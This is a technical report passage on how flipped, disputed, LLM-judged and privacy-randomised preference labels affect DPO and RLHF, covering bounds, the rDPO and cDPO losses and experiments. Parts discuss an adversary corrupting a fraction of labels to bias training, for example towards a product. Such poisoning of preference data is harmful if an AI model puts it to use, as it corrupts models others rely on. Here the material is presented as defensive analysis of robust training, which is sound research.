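# How noisy, synthetic and privacy-protected preference data affects direct preference optimisation and RLHF

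## How DPO and RLHF use preference data, and how that data goes wrong

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful and harmless. Much of this later training uses preference data, which people create by comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the judgments without a separate reward model.

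The judgments are rarely free of flaws. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other. Language models now write most of the responses and often choose between them, and an organisation may insert errors on purpose to protect its annotators' privacy. Researchers disagree about how much each of these flaws damages a model and whether the damage depends on the training method.

Papers differ on whether DPO is a form of RLHF. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one, whereas *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) contrasts RLHF, an "indirect" approach, with DPO, a "direct" one. Because this report compares the two, RLHF here means only the two-stage method.

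### One preference pair under RLHF

Both methods use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is preferred. In the TL;DR summarisation data that OpenAI used, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, each prompt is a public Reddit post, a language model wrote the candidate summaries, and annotators indicated which summary they preferred. For one such post, x, let y₁ be the preferred summary and y₂ the other.

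Both methods treat the label as the outcome of a partly random choice. They assume that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people choose the better response more reliably as the gap between the two rewards widens. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives this assumption a precise form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

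The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 1 means that 73% of choices go to y₁, and a margin of 3 means 95%. These percentages depend only on the margin, so adding the same constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change them. Under this model, choices can be inconsistent even when they are all recorded correctly. At a margin of 1, 27% go to the response with the lower reward.

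RLHF starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. A copy of this model serves as the reference policy, π₀ ("policy" being the usual word for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses). The reward model is typically another copy with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training it on the pair means reducing the loss

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

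The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores y₁ one point above y₂, and 1.31 if it scores y₁ one point below. Over many pairs, training pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones.

After that the pair has done its work. In the second stage the policy π writes fresh responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

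KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference policy, and β controls how heavily that movement is penalised. In practice, each sampled response y receives the reward r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], so a response loses reward if the policy has become much more likely than the reference policy to produce it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

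The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO clips its objective so that no single update moves the policy far from its previous version (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). It also needs a critic, an additional model that estimates the expected reward, so that training can reinforce responses that earn more than that. Newer algorithms such as GRPO drop the critic to save computation, but they still train the policy on scores for newly sampled text.

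### The same pair under DPO

DPO is appealing partly because it skips the reward model, and a good one is hard to build. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO with the point that a poorly trained reward model can greatly harm the policy that learns from it.

The derivation of DPO begins with the objective that RLHF maximises. For any reward function, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

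π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive. But the equation also works in reverse, as an expression for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

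Here the constant in the Bradley-Terry model pays off. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for y₁ and y₂ and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for the pair:

−log σ( β log[ π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ] )

The policy's own log-probability ratios have taken the place of the reward, and for this reason Rafailov and colleagues speak of an implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training then makes y₁ about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and y₂ about 148 times less likely. Each log ratio has moved by 5, the implicit margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the policy now implies a 73% preference for y₁. (Factors of this size are unremarkable, since the probability of a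 whole summary is the product of the probabilities of all its words.)

The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, has one part that increases the log-probability of y₁ and another that decreases that of y₂. Both parts are multiplied by the same weight, which is β times the probability that the policy assigns to the ordering that contradicts the label. Leaving β aside, the weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 when the margin is 1, and 0.73 when the margin is −1. Pairs that the policy ranks against their labels therefore count for more. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

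DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels, so a mislabelled pair gains weight as the policy learns the true ordering from other pairs. The same happens in the RLHF reward model, because its loss has the same logistic shape.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt, and that it has the same optimal policy as RLHF. But the two methods use the data differently. DPO trains the policy directly on the two summaries of the Reddit post, with each step pushing the probability of the preferred summary up and that of the other down. RLHF uses the summaries only to help fit the reward model, which generalises from all the pairs. PPO then uses the reward model's scores to adjust the probability of texts that the policy has just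 written. If an annotator picked the worse summary by accident, DPO pushes probability directly towards that summary. In RLHF, the mistake alters the reward model and reaches the policy through the scores of texts that no annotator has seen. Other pairs may outweigh the mistake in those scores, or it may spread to many similar texts. Much also depends on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that a trained policy might produce.

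### Labels that name the wrong response

The simplest account of a faulty label is a random flip. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that something then reverses each label with a fixed probability p, the flip rate, below one half. If a fraction P of honest choices would favour y₁, the share of recorded labels that favour it becomes

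(1 − p) × P + p × (1 − P)

When P is 90% and the flip rate is 20%, the recorded share is 74%, so a true reward margin of 2.2 appears as about 1.05. Random flips at this rate preserve the order of the two responses but shrink the apparent margin between them, and even a unanimous preference appears no stronger than 80%. At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information. Corrected losses rely on the fact that the distortion follows a known formula, so someone who knows the flip rate p can undo it on average. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the trainer knows p, but in practice they choose it by trial on held-out data.

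A uniform flip rate is unrealistic because some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this directly by having ten participants judge 75 of their own comparisons again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases overall, in 73.9% of those where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it only slightly better. The sample is small, and because the scale included a tie, some mismatches may not be reversals. But the pattern is as expected, with close calls producing the least stable labels. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for some of this instability, since it predicts near-even splits at small margins. Errors become a problem when their rate depends on something other than the margin, such as an annotator's dislike of long answers,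 because they then consistently favour one kind of response.

Disagreement between different people is even greater. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items, counting a tie as a separate answer. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. On the full dataset, that rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties within a pair of annotators are broken. Using only the items where each pair agreed avoids that choice but leaves out most of the hard cases. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

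Such figures are not flip rates, because annotators can disagree without either label being wrong. One reader may want a 50-word answer on whether gold or silver makes the better gift, while another wants 350 words. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) set aside pairs on which annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, and found opposing preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten categories, several of which could apply at once. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%.

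The flip model assumes that every pair has a correct label, which noise may reverse, but much real disagreement involves pairs with no correct label. A majority vote among annotators hides this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted almost as strong a preference on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on, even when the models were trained on every individual label. In their survey of DPO data, Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish between differences among annotators, pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, and actual noise.

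Some bad labels are deliberate. Zhou and colleagues borrow a standard model from robust statistics, in which an adversary inspects the whole dataset and may then set the labels of up to a fraction α of the pairs. An adversary with α at 5% can alter as many labels as random flipping at a 5% rate, but can also choose the pairs that matter most and bias all the errors in the same direction, for instance by marking as preferred every response that mentions a certain product. Collecting more data averages out random flips, but not the attack if the adversary controls a constant share of the data.

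### Labels and responses that come from a machine

Human labels are expensive, so many developers replace some or all of them with the choices of an LLM judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data automatically, compares human and LLM choices on 300 samples. Human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of the samples, humans and LLMs agreed on between nearly 80% and 90.33%, and LLMs agreed with other LLMs on more than 90%.

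High agreement among machine judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judges with the same bias will make the same errors. Such errors are more like the annotator's dislike of long answers than like random flips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. A judge given the same facts matched the participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Both kinds of evaluator chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. The task is unusually private, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and those in *TaP*.

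Judges can also respond to features unrelated to quality. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref and swapped the order of the two responses. One model reversed its verdict on 44.6% of items, and the other two each did so on about 24%. When only the output format changed, one of the judges agreed with its earlier verdicts on just 47.2% of a 500-item sample.

Machine labels are not always inferior to human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several labelling methods against a human-verified set. Of the LLM-based methods, unaided LLMs agreed with the set least. Human guidance raised agreement, and adding similar, already verified examples to the LLM's prompt raised it further, above that of human annotators without such help.

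A pair of machine-written responses can be of little use even when its label is correct. In the broad sense, synthetic preference data is any set of pairs whose responses, labels or both come from a model, so TL;DR qualifies because it includes model-written summaries. For training, it matters which model wrote the responses. In the original DPO recipe, the reference policy writes both, so the data starts out on-policy, meaning that it consists of text the model in training would produce. Many developers prefer to reuse a public dataset that another model wrote. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference policy on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch between the policy and the data. If the mismatch remains, the labels may accurately describe differences between texts that the policy would never write.

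### Noise that protects people

A label can itself be sensitive. Someone who chooses between two answers to a political or ethical question may reveal a belief or a group membership, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Differential privacy is the standard way to limit such leaks. It requires that the outcome of a computation barely depend on any one record. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

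P( M(D) in O ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) in O ) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance that some methods need. Suppose δ is 0 and an attacker thinks an annotator was equally likely to have preferred either of two answers. Seeing the output of a procedure with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's confidence in one answer to at most 73%. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

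The guarantee depends on what counts as a difference in one record. Record privacy protects the prompt, both responses and the label. A patient who describes symptoms to a health assistant and then rates two replies needs record privacy because the prompt is confidential. Label privacy protects only the label and treats the texts as public. It suits datasets like TL;DR, where anyone can read the Reddit post and only the annotator's choice is private. Jiang and colleagues call their version of label privacy "preference privacy".

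Randomised response is the classic way to obtain label privacy. Stanley Warner devised it in 1965 for surveys on questions that people tend to evade. Before anyone else sees a label, a random draw either keeps it or flips it, and the flip has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

The chance of keeping the label is then exactly e^ε times the chance of flipping it, the ratio the definition allows. At ε = 1, 27% of labels are flipped. The flip can happen on the annotator's own device, so the organisation training the model never holds the true label. This is called local privacy. The table applies the earlier formula for random flips to a pair on which 90% of honest choices favour the same response.

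| ε | Flip rate p | Share of recorded labels that favour the 90% choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 60% |
| 1 | 27% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 86% |

The training method cannot distinguish these flips from accidental ones, but the trainer knows their rate exactly. Randomising the same label more than once weakens the privacy guarantee. Two independent draws at ε = 1 together guarantee only ε = 2, so a careful system draws once and keeps the result.

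DP-SGD, the usual tool for record privacy, adds noise during training. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the result to update the parameters. DP-SGD computes the gradient of each example separately, shortens any that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to the clipped gradients before the update. If the limit is 1, a preference pair whose gradient has length 5 has no more influence than one whose gradient has length 1, and the noise is large enough to hide whether either pair was present. Since the prompt, the responses and the label all influence training through that gradient, DP-SGD protects all of them. A developer can apply it to the reward model's loss or to the DPO loss. However, it adds noise to every parameter and needs a lot of memory. Jiang and colleagues put the gradient of a single DPO example at more than 100 gigabytes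 for a model with over 30 billion parameters.

Both techniques also rely on a property of differential privacy called post-processing. Anyone may compute anything from the output of a differentially private procedure without weakening the privacy guarantee, provided that they do not use the original data again. For example, a developer who has trained a reward model with DP-SGD can use it to score a million new responses to public prompts, and the guarantee to the people whose preferences were used in training does not change.

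## The case that label noise harms both methods alike

Although DPO and RLHF look very different as training pipelines, they minimise the same kind of loss on the same labels. If wrong labels do their damage through that loss, they should harm both methods equally. Zhou and colleagues make this case most precisely, showing that under certain assumptions both methods reduce to logistic regression, the standard way of estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on measured features. A limit on the regression's error then limits how far the policy from either method can fall short of the best one.

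### One regression behind both methods

Suppose that a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), describes each response, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A toy version for the Reddit summaries might have two features, accuracy and length, with weights of 2 and −2. If y₁ scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and y₂ scores 0.2 and 0.8, the features differ by 0.6 and −0.5. The reward margin is then 2 × 0.6 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2.2, and the Bradley-Terry model implies that people choose y₁ about 90% of the time. In general,

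P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( θ · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] )

where θ is the list of weights and the dot stands for the weighted sum. This is a logistic regression with the feature difference as its input and the label as its outcome, so fitting the reward model means estimating θ.

For DPO, Zhou and colleagues assume a log-linear policy. The log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of the same features, minus a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

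P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β(θ_π − θ₀) · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] )

Here θ_π holds the weights of the trained policy and θ₀ those of the reference policy. DPO therefore estimates the same weights as the reward model, written as β(θ_π − θ₀). With β at 0.5, learning reward weights of 2 and −2 means changing the policy's weights by 4 and −4. Both methods fit the reward weights to the same labels with the same loss, and label errors can affect the final policy only through that estimate.

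### How flipped labels shrink the margin

With a flip rate of 20%, as in the earlier example, 74% of the recorded labels for this pair favour y₁. If the pair has many labels, the average loss at a fitted margin m is

−0.74 log σ(m) − 0.26 log σ(−m)

The expected loss is smallest where σ(m) = 0.74, which gives a margin of about 1.05 instead of 2.20. The calculation is the same whether m comes from the reward model's scores or from DPO's implicit rewards, so label noise shrinks the margin by the same amount in both methods.

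RLHF must still turn its scores into a policy, but this step doesn't correct the error from the flipped labels. In the ideal policy, a margin m multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(m/β). Suppose the reference policy produces the two summaries equally often and β is again 0.5. Clean labels would make y₁ about 81 times as likely as y₂, while the flipped labels make it only about 8 times as likely. DPO reaches the same factor of 8 directly, because its log ratios must differ by 1.05 / 0.5. When either policy produces one of the two summaries, it produces the worse one 11% of the time with the flipped labels, compared with 1.2% with clean labels.

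Random label flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones, so a developer cannot fully compensate in either method by lowering β, as they could if noise divided every margin by the same number. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 60% keeps about 59% of its margin, one of 90% keeps 48%, and one of 99% keeps only 29%. Since even a unanimous preference appears no stronger than 80%, no fitted margin can exceed log 4, or about 1.39.

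This uneven compression also makes the labels inconsistent. Suppose a third summary, y₃, loses to y₂ by 2.2, so that y₁ should beat y₃ by 4.4. After the flips, the comparisons of y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃ each show a margin of 1.05, which add up to 2.1, but the direct comparison of y₁ with y₃ shows only 1.34. No set of rewards fits all three margins, so both methods can only fit them approximately.

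RLHF and DPO settle on the same imperfect reward if they can choose from the same set of rewards. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, the two methods produce equally good policies if the reward functions that the reward model can represent are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies. This holds even when neither method can represent the true reward. Their theorem covers labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the reasoning carries over to flipped labels, since fitting the same data by the same criterion over the same set of rewards selects the same reward.

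### The error bounds, term by term

A real dataset is finite, so the estimate also contains random error. Zhou and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall, meaning the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the trained one. Suppose an adversary first sets up to a fraction α of the labels, and randomised response then flips each label for privacy. Leaving out constants, a small regularisation term and a term for the desired confidence, the bound is

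shortfall ≤ K × (1/γ) × [ √α + c(ε) × √(d/n) ]

Here n is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of features, and K depends on coverage. The bounds for RLHF and DPO differ only in coverage, so the terms inside the square brackets are the same for both.

The factor √(d/n) is the ordinary error from learning from a limited sample. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker rate for DPO with random flips in the general case. At that rate, the error falls only with the fourth root of n, so halving it would take sixteen times as many pairs. Zhou and colleagues show that the same corrected algorithm achieves the better rate.

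The privacy factor is

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) = 1 / (1 − 2p)

Flipping labels with probability p shrinks the gap between the shares of labels for and against a response to 1 − 2p times its true size. To recover the true gap, the trainer has to multiply the recorded gap by c(ε) = 1/(1 − 2p), which multiplies its random error by the same factor. Accidental flips have the same effect if the trainer knows their rate, and a rate of 20% multiplies the error by 1.67. Because random error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, offsetting the larger error takes c(ε)² times as many pairs.

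| ε | Flip rate p | c(ε) | Pairs needed for the same random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | about 400 times as many |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | 17 times |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 5% | 1.10 | 1.2 times |

In the factor 1/γ, γ is the slope of the sigmoid curve σ at the largest margin Zhou and colleagues allow. Where the curve is flat, a small error in the share of labels favouring one response becomes a large error in the reward. 1/γ is about 11 if margins can reach 2.2, and about 101 if they can reach 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% preference. Nearly all theoretical results on learning from Bradley-Terry preferences contain this factor.

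The term in α, the fraction of corrupted data, doesn't depend on the sample size n, so more data doesn't reduce the effect of this kind of attack. In the general bound the term is √α, so 1% corruption contributes 0.1 before the other factors apply. Zhou and colleagues, again for RLHF, replace √α with α under the stronger assumption that the feature differences in the data vary in every direction. The same 1% corruption then contributes only 0.01.

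Later work obtains the smaller term without that assumption, though against a weaker adversary. *SquareχPO* (2025) studies Huber corruption, in which each label independently has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad distribution, so the adversary cannot inspect the whole dataset before choosing which labels to corrupt. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) shows that the SquareχPO algorithm, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, has an error term in α rather than the √α of the original analysis. The new bound also does not require the linear model. It covers any finite set of policies that contains the best one, and replaces d with the logarithm of the number of policies.

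These formulas are upper limits, and two methods with the same upper limit could still perform differently. However, the privacy factor c(ε) also appears in known lower bounds, so at least for strong privacy, no method that sees only the randomised labels can avoid an increase in error of this order. A separate reward model cannot recover information that randomisation has removed from the labels.

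The bounds assume that the trainer corrects the loss for the known flip rate. With the ordinary loss, a reward model or a DPO policy would keep its shrunken margins no matter how many pairs it was trained on.

### Corruption before and after randomisation

An annotator who misreports a preference corrupts the label before it is randomised for privacy. Labels can also be corrupted afterwards, either by someone who tampers with the stored dataset or by an annotator who bypasses the randomiser on their own device and sends a label of their choice. Zhou and colleagues find that corruption after randomisation does more harm. In their bounds, it raises the corruption term from √α to c(ε)√α in the general case, and from α to c(ε)α under the stronger coverage assumption.

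Suppose 90% of honest labels favour y₁ and ε is 1, so randomisation flips 27% of them. Without interference, 68.5% of the randomised labels favour y₁, and the trainer's correction recovers 90%. If an adversary changes 5% of all labels from y₁ to y₂ before randomisation, the true share drops to 85% and the randomised share to 66.2%, and the correction gives 85%, which is 5 points too low. If the adversary makes the same change after randomisation, the share favouring y₁ drops from 68.5% to 63.5%, and the correction gives 79.2%. This estimate is 10.8 points too low, or 5 points multiplied by c(1), which is 2.16.

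If an adversary corrupts labels before they are randomised, randomisation shrinks the adversary's change together with the honest preference, and the correction restores both to their original size. Corruption after randomisation does more damage because the correction enlarges a change that was never shrunk. The enlargement grows as privacy gets stronger. At ε = 0.1, changing 1% of the randomised labels moves the estimated share by 20 points.

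The exact factor is still unsettled in some cases. Zhou and colleagues believe c(ε) is correct under the stronger coverage assumption, but suspect √c(ε) might be enough in general. For Huber corruption, Weng and colleagues obtain a term of α when corruption comes first and c(ε)α when it comes last. They match these terms to known lower bounds, except for the coverage factor.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues test on a neural network whether the order of corruption and privacy randomisation matters. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 preference pairs about financial decisions, with the low-risk answer preferred over the high-risk one. They fine-tuned GPT2-large on the low-risk answers, then trained it on noisy versions of the pairs with a corrected DPO loss. Llama 3 70B judged the trained model's answers against those of the fine-tuned model. With ε at 1 and 10% corruption, the trained model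 won 69.6% of comparisons when corruption came first and 65.4% when randomisation came first. With ε at 0.5, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 5 points at ε = 1 and under 3 points at ε = 0.5, so only the gap at ε = 0.5, the stronger privacy setting, is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. In this experiment corruption always makes a label wrong, and later randomisation flips some of them back. At ε = 0.5 the procedure leaves about 40% of labels wrong when corruption comes first and 44% when it comes last, a difference that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on more wrong labels would probably do worse under almost any theory. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO with privacy noise alone, and its win rate fell from 60.4% at ε = 0.5 to 55.4% at ε = 0.1. But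 they trained no RLHF model, so the experiment cannot show whether noise harms both methods alike.

### Do the assumptions hold for a large network?

The reduction assumes that the features are known in advance and shared by both models, that the models can represent the true reward and the best policy, and that optimisation finds the exact solution. Language models fit none of these assumptions well.

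A reward model and a policy don't naturally share features, even when they have the same architecture. The reward model only has to score a finished text, whereas the policy has to choose each word in light of how the rest of the text is likely to go, so it has to learn a more complicated function. Shi and colleagues confirm that DPO and reward learning need the same number of samples when both are linear in the features of whole responses, as in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues. But when they model the policy word by word, they construct a task in which the reward model needs far fewer pairs than DPO, even without label noise.

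RLHF and DPO can also perform differently when only one of the two models, the policy or the reward model, can represent its target. With unlimited data, a perfect reward model and a limited policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. With a limited reward model and a policy class that contains the best policy, DPO has the advantage. Shi and colleagues tested both situations on GPT2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy, and DPO with the limited reward model. The experiments used online DPO, which collects labels on fresh responses from the current policy, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO with a fixed dataset.

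*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds that DPO and RLHF match closely when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. To a good approximation, reward functions then fall into groups that produce the same RLHF policy update, and DPO's implicit rewards include exactly one member of each group. But DPO's loss may not select the member that matches the true reward, so the two methods can still reach different policies. The paper modifies DPO to push it towards the RLHF solution.

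A different part of the argument fails when the model memorises labels. The fitted margin of 1.05 came from many labels on one comparison, but real datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair. In a linear model with far more pairs than features, every weight depends on many pairs, and the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. A large network learns its own features and typically has many more parameters than the dataset has pairs, so it can give each pair its own margin. For a pair with a single label, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Zhou and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the size of the weights.

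The assumption of a fixed, modest set of features fails here. A network with enough capacity may well represent the true reward, so realisability can still hold. But exact optimisation becomes harmful, because a network that exactly minimises the training loss has learned every flipped label with great confidence.

Developers usually stop long before that point. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this earlier stage of training, in which the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They study DPO and related losses, and measure the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In their theory, prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferred answers, and the internal representations of each group cluster around a direction of their own. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error stays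 close to zero for flip rates up to

1/2 − (a term proportional to √(log N / N))

where N is the number of training pairs. The tighter the clusters, the smaller this term. With loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2p)², apart from logarithmic factors. This is c(ε)² again, from a quite different analysis. Im and Li obtain nearly the same results for noise that depends on the true margin and affects close calls most.

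They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a certain behaviour, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The model's representations separated the statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" much more clearly than those about a "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the well-separated behaviour stayed high up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the other started to fall almost linearly at a lower one. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours better and stayed accurate at higher flip rates, while a smaller model with 3 billion parameters separated them less well and was less robust to noise. The flip rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage, since a rate of 20% can be harmless with one combination of model and dataset and harmful with another.

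Random flips shrink the margin between two responses but preserve their order, so a model can rank almost every new pair correctly and still write the worse response too often, as in the example where the worse response's share rose from 1.2% to 11%. Im and Li didn't train a separate reward model either. A reward model learns from the same kind of loss, so their results make it plausible that one would resist flips similarly early in training. But neither their theory nor the regression of Zhou and colleagues covers a network that has already memorised its wrong labels.

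## The case that DPO can be repaired by changing its loss

Many researchers accept that wrong labels hurt DPO but blame its loss rather than training a policy directly on preference pairs. The loss determines how far each pair moves the model. A loss that gives doubtful labels less influence, or that cancels the effect of label errors on average, could make DPO robust without a reward model or cleaner data. The proposed losses differ mainly in what the trainer has to know about the errors.

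### How hard a wrong label pushes

DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Leaving β aside, the weight on a pair is

ψ = σ(−m)

where m is the implicit reward margin in favour of the labelled winner. Suppose the policy has learned from many similar pairs to favour accurate summaries by a margin of 3. A new pair with a correct label has m = 3 and a weight of 0.05. If the annotator picked the wrong summary, m is −3 and the weight is 0.95, so one wrong label pushes as hard as 20 correct ones.

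Flips change the average push as well. Take a comparison on which honest annotators always choose y₁, and let ψ be the weight of a correct label. A share 1 − p of the labels pushes towards y₁ with weight ψ, and a share p pushes towards y₂ with weight 1 − ψ. The net push towards y₁ is

(1 − p)ψ − p(1 − ψ) = ψ − p

The average step reaches zero when ψ equals p. At a flip rate of 20%, this happens at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, which is the same ceiling that follows from the logistic regression. At any larger margin, the average step favours the worse response.

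Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preference labels reversed. Even with a smaller β, the model got a lower reward than one trained on clean labels.

### Smoothing the labels, or subtracting the error

Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, proposed an early repair in 2023. His conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing, which treats each label as probably rather than certainly right. If L(given) is the DPO loss for the recorded label and L(reversed) the loss for the opposite one, cDPO minimises

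(1 − p) × L(given) + p × L(reversed)

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this lowers the weight on every pair from ψ to ψ − p. With p at 0.2, a pair's weight falls to zero when its margin reaches 1.39. Above that the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. The policy is therefore not driven to memorise a single label with ever greater confidence, as it is under the ordinary loss.

However, smoothing has the same effect on average as flipping the labels a second time, so it doesn't undo the original flips. If 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference appears as 74%, and smoothing at the same rate lowers it to 64%. The fitted margin, which should be 2.20, falls to 1.05 and then to 0.59.

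Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO (rDPO) to remove the bias. Their loss subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

[ (1 − p) × L(given) − p × L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2p)

At p = 0.2, the rDPO loss is 1.33 × L(given) − 0.33 × L(reversed). Suppose the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. The rDPO loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Four labels in five are correct, so the average rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss with clean labels.

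The correction increases variance. The two possible values lie 1.67 apart instead of 1, and the correction multiplies this gap by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 5 at a flip rate of p = 0.4. The weight on each pair rises from ψ to ψ + p/(1 − 2p), so at p = 0.2 it never falls below 0.33. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, rDPO therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction than plain DPO on a mislabelled pair. The method depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among pairs that concern the same preference.

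That dependence matters for a large network that can fit each pair separately. The rDPO loss on a single pair has no lower limit, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the margin grows. A policy that memorises a wrong label can therefore keep reducing its loss by becoming more certain of that label. The theory behind rDPO excludes this case by limiting the margins.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues used GPT2-large to continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with clearly different rewards and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which equalled DPO on clean labels. The task was easy, with a single criterion, and the flips matched the assumed noise model exactly.

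### Giving less weight to pairs the policy disputes

Some losses need no estimate of the flip rate. Dr. DPO, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, replaces the average loss over the pairs with

−β′ × log( average of exp(−L / β′) )

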